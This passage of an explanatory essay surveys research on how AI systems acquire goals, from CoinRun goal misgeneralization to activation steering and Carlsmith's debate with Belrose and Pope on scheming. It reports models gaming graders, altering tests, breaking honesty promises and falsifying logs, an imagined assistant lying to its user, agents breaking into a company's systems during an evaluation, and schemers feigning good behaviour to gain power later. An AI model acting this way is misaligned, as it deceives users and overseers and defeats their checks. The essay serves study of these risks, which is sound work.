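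The agent in the corridor needs a second policy, such as always moving left, which gives $(0.9, 0)$ for a move left and $(0.729, 0)$ for a move right. Barreto and colleagues proved that if an agent always chooses the action with the highest value under any of its policies, it will do at least as well as the best single policy, minus at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in its estimated values. With a discount of 0.9, that is 20 times the error. With both policies, the corridor agent now goes left without new learning, but it has to store 24 numbers instead of the table's six.

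*Successor Feature Sets* (2021) describes the method as a middle ground between learning with a model of the environment and learning without one. The method's main limit is that the reward must be a weighted sum of the features. If the features of a fruit are "ripe" and "washed", and the new goal is to collect fruit that is both, no pair of weights can give a reward of 1 to fruit with both properties and 0 to all other fruit. Barreto and colleagues note that any reward fits the formula if it is itself one of the features, but then the designer has to think of the goal before the agent learns.

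A goal-conditioned policy takes both the goal and the situation as inputs. For example, one network could learn to go to cell 1 when it receives a "1" and to cell 5 when it receives a "5". Switching goals then takes no extra work, because the developer has already trained the network on many goals. The network may not do anything sensible with a goal unlike the ones it was trained on.

In another sense, changing the input doesn't change what such a system steers towards. If training left it with a general tendency to do what the input specifies, a user who changes the input is relying on that tendency, not replacing it. If training also left it with an aversion to cell 2, the aversion would remain whichever number the user typed.

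AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser, keeps its goal fairly separate from the rest of its design but allows only some goals. It predicts its future inputs and chooses actions according to how good those inputs will be. A designer could replace the reward signal with another function of the inputs, such as the amount of red in a camera image. But it is hard to give AIXI a goal about anything beyond those inputs, such as making diamonds, which is Arbital's example.

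### What a general agent has to know

Few developers give their agents an explicit model of their environment, so it matters whether agents learn one in training. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently general agents must learn one.

Their theorem is about agents that accept a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has to succeed at every such goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Then the agent's choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ such that

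$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is one half and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for an agent that can handle 51 steps, and about 0.011 for one that can handle 5,001.

In the proof, the estimate comes from offering the agent something like a series of bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. We ask the agent either to turn left and then have the door open on at most $k$ of the next 100 pulls, or to turn right and then have it open on more than $k$. Its first turn shows which outcome is more likely. If a nearly perfect agent turns right when $k$ is below 70 and left when $k$ is 70 or more, the door must open on about 70% of pulls.

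The theorem requires a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also requires that the agent observes everything and never acts at random, but Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both conditions and showed that a narrower range of goals is enough. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals, but they still recovered the map with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

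An accurate map is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal in the same environment, without further experience. In principle, a developer could extract the map from a capable agent and give it to a planner with a different goal. An agent that does well at many long tasks can't save space by leaving the map out, which weakens Millidge's argument about stored information.

But the theorem doesn't imply that the goal is a separate part of the agent or would be easy to replace. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy contains the map, not that the agent uses it to plan. The map may also omit rare events, which could matter for another goal. Extracting it could be impractical, since an environment with 1,000 states and five actions has five million possible transitions to estimate.

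The theorem also assumes an agent that already pursues many goals on request, so it doesn't apply to the agent with the value table, which learned only to reach cell 5. It depends on long tasks too, because Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at every goal concerning its next step while its choices give no information about the probabilities. The theorem is therefore most relevant to systems that carry out long and varied instructions, as developers increasingly want language models to do.

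### Giving a language model its goal in words

A language model works much like a goal-conditioned policy, with the prompt as the goal input. The same weights can draft a contract or look for mistakes in one. One reader of Millidge's argument suggested that such models should be good at any goal plausible given their training data, or roughly any goal a person might have. If so, they are very flexible at run time, but less so for strange goals.

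Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on a task similar to a two-dimensional version of the corridor. The model saw a text map with walls and had to reach a goal square. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers swapped the start and goal squares. A value table learned for the original goal would have sent the agent the wrong way, so in this respect the model behaved like the planner.

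The model was less flexible about keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. Keys are usually useful in games, and the model seems to have kept some tendency to pick them up even when they didn't help it reach its goal.

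Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised the goal of noughts and crosses. They told models to take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first player to hold three that added up to 15 won. This is equivalent to noughts and crosses because the numbers fit in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. Most of the models played about as well under the disguises as under the ordinary rules. But when the researchers added five to every number, the share of optimal moves fell from 88% to 78.5% for GPT-5 nano and from 90.1% to 77.9% for GPT-OSS 120B.

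The models also wrote more text per move as the disguises got harder, so their flexibility required more computation, as a planner's does. But the disguises didn't change the goal, which was still to win. A better test of independence would be to ask the models to lose and see whether they were as good at losing as at winning. A small preliminary test in *Absurd World* (2026) is closer to this. Models had to work out who had won a game of opening doors, and did worse when the winning rule was unfamiliar. But they only had to judge the result, so the test measured how well they understood an unfamiliar goal, not how well they could pursue one.

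### Where the model keeps a requested goal

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model a list of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose combined output encoded the next task before the model began to write it. When they copied this output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model wrote C++ code for at least part of the same task in up to 96% of cases. A small goal of this kind can therefore be moved between settings while the model's programming skills stay intact.

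The encoding also persisted while the model carried out the task. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task from the prompt and comparing it with the code written so far, instead of carrying the goal forward internally. That would explain why changing the prompt changes the goal so effectively. It would also make the network less like a planner that stores its goal in one replaceable place. When the researchers stopped the 122 heads from reading the task, the model could still do it most of the time, and performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. A user had also requested these tasks. A goal acquired in training wouldn't be in the prompt, so nobody could remove it by editing the prompt.

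Replacing a model's reasoning text can also be an effective way to change its behavior. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B in a similar grid with a key and a door. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its action usually followed the new text. Editing its internal activations had much less effect, even though the researchers could read relevant information from them.

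### Changing behaviour through activations

Activation steering is an attempt to create such a control. In a common version, researchers collect pairs of answers, one showing a trait and the other its opposite, and average the differences between the model's activations on the two. They then add a multiple of this average to the activations while the model runs. This leaves the weights unchanged, whereas changing a goal by further training would alter them.

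Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how steering affects a model's skills. He tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters and seven traits, including a survival instinct and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). For each trait, he chose the strongest effect that seemed to lower scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three capability tests, then checked it on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the interventions both changed the trait and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7% with a limit of 3 points and 76.8% with a limit of 5. Moderate changes are therefore often possible with a small loss of capability, though interventions that passed could still damage skills outside the three tests.

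Other results on steering vary a lot. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the coherence of a model's answers averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 when the researchers asked for the trait in a prompt. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered its score on a broad knowledge exam by 16 points. The same method did little damage when the target was compassion. The honesty version had wrongly classified many ordinary inputs as dishonest and applied corrections to them.

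If the same weights can show a trait coherently after a prompt, then the trait and the skill are compatible, and the steering itself probably causes much of this damage. Not all of it, then, is evidence that goals and skills are inseparable. *Why Steering Works* (2026) suggests that strong steering pushes activations away from the patterns that the rest of the network learned to handle.

Results from gentler methods support this explanation. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding to them, which mostly preserved performance on standard tests, except in one model with three billion parameters. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) adjusted fewer than 0.1% of neurons to make models perform any of 12 tasks. This often worked as well as putting ten worked examples in the prompt.

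It is less clear that these methods change goals. Raj measured traits by how models chose between two prepared answers, and found that the effects carried over unevenly when the models wrote freely. A model that more often picks the answer about avoiding shutdown may not pursue its own survival in a new situation. Steering of this kind also requires examples of a goal and its opposite, which a developer can't collect if nobody has noticed that the system has the goal.

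## How training produces goals nobody intended

Developers can steer a model away from a goal only after someone notices it, and good results in training may give nobody a reason to look. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) imagine an AI assistant that arranges Alice's social life. Alice usually meets her friends in restaurants, so an assistant that tries to book whatever she prefers will make the same bookings as one that tries to book restaurants. Then a pandemic starts and Alice asks for a video call. The first assistant would set one up, but the second might try to get her to a restaurant by reminding her how much she misses the curry or lying to her about the risk of infection.

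Before the pandemic, both assistants would earn the same score. Training could therefore produce either one, depending on its inductive bias and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. In specification gaming, the training objective itself was wrong. For example, a coding model that learns to alter the tests its programs must pass scores well on the measure its developers chose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of this problem, attributes it partly to developers having to compress complicated wishes into a single number or a pass-or-fail check.

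*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two failures by their scores. A system that games its objective still scores highly on it, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the training reward in the new situation. A better scoring rule would help with the coding model, but Alice's assistant may already have had the right score, her satisfaction, and needed more varied experience. One system can also suffer from both failures, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

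### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, using small agents in simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

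*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. Its agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but the coin is often on the way, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran past coins without seeking them out, so its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

The same thing happened in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They trained another agent to reach a yellow line at a random location, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether the agent made a mistake depends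 on which the designers wanted.

In the last game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in a corner of the screen. Arghal and colleagues found a milder version of this behavior in GPT-OSS-20B, which habitually picked up useless keys.

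### What a few random coins changed

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares increased the effect. The reward, network type and learning algorithm stayed the same, so the change in the agents' goal came from the choice of training levels.

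The agents had little incentive to change. An agent that ignored the coin would still touch it by accident in more than half of the random levels. When these made up 2% of the training levels, ignoring the coin would lower its average training score by only about 1%. Many stranger rules would also have fitted the mixed levels, but the agents mostly learned the intended one.

This supports the view that training choices decide the goal. A developer could have used the same method to get either an agent that runs right or one that collects coins, by changing the setting for the coins. In this small world, at least, feasible methods lead to more than one goal, as implementation dependence requires, and the developer can influence which one.

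The result is less reassuring about whether developers can use this influence. The researchers knew that the coin's position was the problem, and they added levels like the ones in the test. In the maze, they placed the cheese at random within a region around the usual corner. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. Small changes probably helped little because heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese. To be useful, variety in training has to include situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to clearly different behavior, which is hard to arrange if nobody has thought of the rivals. For example, few people training a scheduling assistant in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic.

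*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a way to give rare but informative levels more weight in training. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed set of levels. If the coin is away from the end in only one level in 10,000, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most a ten-thousandth of what is achievable. An agent's regret is the difference between the best reward it could have got and the reward it gets. Minimax training is designed to make the largest regret as small as possible, so a single level in which the agent runs past the coin matters a great deal. The paper's experiments were promising, but current versions of the technique don't prevent goal misgeneralization in all cases. The method also needs a way to produce the informative level.

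### Failures beyond the coin

Shah and colleagues found similar failures in a wider range of systems. In one game, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. The researchers trained it in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and it learned to favour shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Shields had never earned it points, so its training had contained the information it needed, but strongly favouring shields had scored well enough. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

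In another game, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so the goals of chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible led to the same behavior. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to chop sustainably. The two goals led to different behavior because the agent had become more skilled, not because the game had changed, so a developer who had tested only the weaker agent would have seen no problem.

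Shah and colleagues found their next example in an agent that another team had built, so they did not have to design the failure. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information to work out that something was wrong. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of skill lowered its score much less than following the wrong partner did.

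It can be hard to tell whether a real case is goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trained its language model InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when somebody asked it how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. If its training included few harmful questions, it may have learned to be informative whatever the request, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the training objective was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the question open because answering it would require knowing how the raters scored answers to harmful requests.

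### Training runs that differ only by chance

The CoinRun agents made the same mistake in several training runs with different random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices). In other systems, the result depends heavily on chance.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and used the same examples, but differed in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer. On new sentences similar to the training examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer about 93% of the time.

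The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to detect a model that relies on words and ignores grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A copy that scored 0% was consistently applying the rule that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This rule was usually right in the training examples.

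Later work suggests that these copies had learned different strategies. Juneja and other researchers divided the 100 copies into those that used grammar and those that relied on shared words, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). They found that the two groups lay in separate basins, which are regions of the space of weights where the training error is low.

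In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source, and they found examples in several fields. They trained one type of image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was only weakly related to accuracy on damaged ones, so picking the run with the best test score wouldn't reliably give the model that handles damage best.

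Some of these differences could matter to patients and users. Ten versions of a system for detecting eye disease performed similarly on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on images from a camera absent from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 language models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees. The correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

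These results show that developers can fix the data, the architecture and the score and still not know which rule a model has learned. They are not examples of goals that differ by chance, because none of these classifiers pursues an outcome in the world. McCoy and colleagues, however, found large differences in only one of six broad categories of test sentence. They also cite an earlier experiment that trained 100 networks of each of six types on examples that fitted two rules equally well. Some types learned the same rule every time, while others mostly followed one rule in some runs and the other rule in different runs. Whether chance matters therefore depends on how strongly the learning process favours one solution.

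### Motives in large language models

Language models can also learn a goal like "go right" in CoinRun. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to choose answers by position, and they did so even on kinds of questions they had not trained on. As in CoinRun, every reward in training was correct. The obvious remedy is to shuffle the options, which is equivalent to moving the coin.

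*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) tests whether models want to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. This motive is much harder to detect, because a model that has it behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and watched whether their behaviour changed too.

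They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy behaves in a certain way, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader for, leaders against}) - R(\text{grader against, leaders for})$$

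A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers tested opposing preferences, the grader's and someone else's, because a simpler test had failed. In that test, they gave documents about coding rules in EU law to a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model inferred that the leaders would want to obey the law and changed its style accordingly. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models aimed to please.

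They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
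|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. It became honest when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. Its tendency to side with the grader also grew, on average, across 14 coding evaluations on matters as trivial as single or double quotation marks. The model's preferences changed comparatively little during training when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leaders and EU law.

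Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained with rewards for cheating on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Here the training score itself was wrong, so specification gaming seems to have strengthened a motive that could then affect other tasks.

Faulty scoring may explain less of what happened to o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a part of o3's reinforcement learning in which successful cheating remained very rare, yet the model increasingly reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. Fixing a faulty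 scoring system may therefore not be enough to stop a model from learning to aim at the score.

These results have several limits. Højmark and colleagues studied unfinished versions of o3, mostly on coding tasks, and they can't rule out that some overlooked feature of the documents favoured the grader. OpenAI found that the model falsified logs in 95.2% of cases at the end of this training, but the released model did so in only 0.7%. Talk of grading and monitoring fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the same test, which could mean that the model had better motives or that it no longer mentioned the old ones. In a sample of ChatGPT's replies from ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03%.

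If models learn to aim at the grader's approval, more varied training may not help as it did in CoinRun. Placing the coin at random in a few training levels worked there because an agent that ran past it lost reward. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve loses no reward, however varied the tasks are. It may even score higher than a model with the intended goal, because it also earns reward where the grader is mistaken. Developers would need another way to tell the two models apart, such as testing how they behave after their beliefs change or examining the networks' internals.

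The same motive may have contributed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, concluded that the agents seemed mainly driven to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers.

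### Goal, habit or error

Psychologists who move a rat's water and see the rat run to the old spot call this a habit. The CoinRun agent also goes to the old spot, but Langosco and colleagues say that it has the wrong goal. Both descriptions can be reasonable, because the choice between them depends on how well the behaviour adapts to new surroundings. A rat that repeats a memorised series of turns will bump into a wall if somebody rearranges the maze. Another agent, trained to find cheese, could reach the upper right corner of mazes it had never seen, even though in many of them it had to move away from the corner for a while. It makes sense to say that this agent steers towards the corner.

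Langosco and colleagues made the distinction precise in a small grid. They asked whether a path $\tau$ was more probable if it came from an agent trying to reach some square or from a device, meaning a rule for moving that has no goal:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ is a possible goal, $d$ is a possible rule, and $\eta$ is the weight each one has before anybody sees the path. When the researchers moved the target and the system walked to the target's old location, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the system was an agent. For a system that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, the probability was 6.7%. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so nobody can simply run it on a language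 model.

CoinRun is a less clear case of a goal than the maze. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 trials. It had learned to move right and avoid obstacles with some skill, not to reach a particular place, which is close to a reflex. The part of its network that estimates future reward gave the highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The part that chooses moves kept the agent going right past that point, so the two parts had not learned the same wrong goal.

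Shah and colleagues use a looser standard. They count a system as having a goal if its behaviour achieves that goal well, even if nothing inside it resembles a desire. The system must also have been capable of achieving the intended goal, which rules out plain incompetence. One of their cases is Gopher, a language model that they asked to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$. They showed it ten examples, each with two unknown values that it had to ask about. When they gave it $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. It could clearly do the arithmetic, but it seems more natural to say that it copied the form of the examples than that it had a goal of asking questions.

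Evidence for a goal is strongest when a system learns something new and then pursues the same end by different means. The test on o3 provides better evidence of this kind than any of the games. The late version kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader wanted, whereas a fixed habit of lying would have shown up under both beliefs. The model's ultimate goal is still unclear. It might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself, and Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish the two.

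One clear case in a small game agent is enough to show that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal, but we can't estimate from such cases how often the failure will occur. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples reveal little about how likely the problem is in practice, because they designed those examples to go wrong.

Larger systems differ from the game agents in ways that could make this failure either less or more likely. The CoinRun agent saw only the pixels on the screen, so it had no way to learn that anybody cared about coins. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it can form a much better idea of the intended goal. Its training text also covers tests, graders and AI training, so it can form goals involving them, which the CoinRun agent could not. If it does learn a wrong goal, extra skill may make things worse. *The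 Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate estimate of what is rewarding. If that estimate is systematically wrong, a better model of the world will reduce clumsy mistakes but also make the agent more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

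## Which goals the learning process favours

When several goals would earn the same score in training, the one a system acquires depends on chance and on the inductive bias of the learning process. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined the most worrying possibility, a "schemer" that does well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AIs, gain power later. Such a system has to understand that it is in training and care about what happens after the current episode, the period whose results affect how training changes it. Carlsmith put the chance of getting a schemer at about 25%, assuming that ordinary methods had produced a goal-directed system sophisticated enough to scheme.

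### Counting the goals that fit

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within each episode. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as getting gold coins or the reward itself. A schemer collects coins now so that it can gain influence later, and it could do this for the sake of paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time. Among the possible models that would score well, there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers. The strict counting argument is that, other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

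Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict counting argument because it treats every individual model as equally likely. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that he ate Chinese food last night, because he may prefer Mexican. Gradient descent could likewise favour non-schemers as a class, even if there are few of them.

Training might also overcome a very large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Carlsmith imagines a ratio of $2^{100}$ to one, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough, and a very large training run might contain more than a million. But the steps help only if something in training distinguishes schemers from the rest, and by assumption both score well. Carlsmith's main hope here is that schemers are at a disadvantage because they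 have to use some of their computation to work out how today's task serves their long-term plans. They might do slightly better without that extra reasoning.

Carlsmith gives more weight to a hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still score well, so unless someone has a good account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this reasoning is unprincipled. It still depends on the number of goals, though less directly. For example, a model might also play along in training because it wants its developers to get a raise, but Carlsmith doesn't take that possibility as seriously because so few goals would lead to it.

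### The same argument about overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied to the strict counting argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network overfits if it learns its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network that does well on new examples has to implement a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything outside its training set. Vastly more functions therefore overfit, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to find one of them.

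Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 problems right is about

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to almost all the other problems, yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems. Networks can also learn the bad solutions. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks got nearly all their training examples right but less than 53% of the test examples, where guessing would give 50%. Many had weights close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%.

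Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give outcomes equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. They cite Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is one third if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, one half if we pick its distance from the centre at random, and one quarter if we pick its midpoint at random. Similarly, a schemer is almost certain if we give every goal equal weight, but the probability is 50% if we give equal weight to "schemer" and "not a schemer".

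The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes repairing the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. This would help the counting argument if a trained system had a slot for its goal that controlled the rest of its behaviour. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such slots, partly because of the drawbacks of flexibility that Millidge describes. They think a goal is only a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Even with a huge number of proposals, they expect the system to find plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrators into cancelling all surgery.

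The hospital example shows that the criterion one part uses to score plans need not be the goal of the whole system. But even if goals are only patterns of behaviour, we still have to predict how those patterns continue in unfamiliar situations, which was the original question.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody refutes the strict argument, since it has the same form and a false conclusion, but it doesn't support so low a figure. Good scores on new examples are strong evidence against memorisation but almost no evidence against scheming. We know that networks rarely overfit badly because researchers have tested millions of them this way. A schemer would pass those tests too, since it would have reason to answer the new examples correctly.

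In his response, Carlsmith counts the hazy argument among those that are agnostic about which goals gradient descent favours, so he doesn't treat it as a claim that all goals are equally likely. In *Summing up “Scheming AIs”*, he asks why anyone would assume that training had produced a non-schemer if many goals lead to scheming and schemers perform almost perfectly. The question is fair, but it shows only that schemers can't be ruled out. Estimating how likely they are requires knowing something about which goals training favours.

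### Weighing goals by length

Some commenters on the essay by Belrose and Pope agreed that goals should not all get equal weight, but still defended counting. One argued that counting and favouring simplicity amount to the same thing. Suppose a learner picks a 40-bit string at random and reads a goal from the start of it, ignoring the rest. If a goal takes 20 bits to specify, the other 20 can be anything, so about a million strings specify it. If a goal takes 35 bits, only 5 are free, so 32 strings specify it. In general, a goal that takes $\ell$ bits is specified by a share $2^{-\ell}$ of all the strings. Counting strings instead of goals therefore favours goals with shorter specifications.

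How much this matters is easy to see in an invented example with one intended goal and 1,000 unintended ones. If all 1,001 are equally likely, the intended goal has a chance of about 0.1%. Now suppose that the intended goal takes 20 bits and each of the others takes 35. Its chance becomes

$$\frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-20} + 1000 \times 2^{-35}} \approx 0.97$$

| Weighting | Length of the intended goal | Length of the 1,000 others | Chance of the intended goal |
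|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | not used | not used | 0.1% |
| By length | 20 bits | 35 bits | 97% |
| By length | 35 bits | 20 bits | 0.000003% |
| By length | 20 bits | 18 bits for one, 35 for the rest | 20% |

A goal ten bits shorter than its rivals outweighs a thousand of them, so the dispute is mostly about which goals are simple for the learner, not how many there are. The last row of the table shows that the typical rival hardly matters either, because a single unintended goal two bits shorter than the intended one makes the intended one unlikely. The number of rivals matters only if it grows very quickly with length, since it would take 32,768 rivals of 35 bits to match the weight of one goal of 20 bits.

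The same commenter argued that the simplest goal, perhaps something like "blackness", would obviously be terrible. Normally the training data would rule it out, because a system that pursued blackness would fail its tasks. But a system that can scheme could have blackness as its goal and still do every task well, so the data wouldn't rule out any goal. The commenter accepted that this reasoning doesn't apply to the small agents in CoinRun, which can't scheme, and that counting gives negligible evidence of doom if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons.

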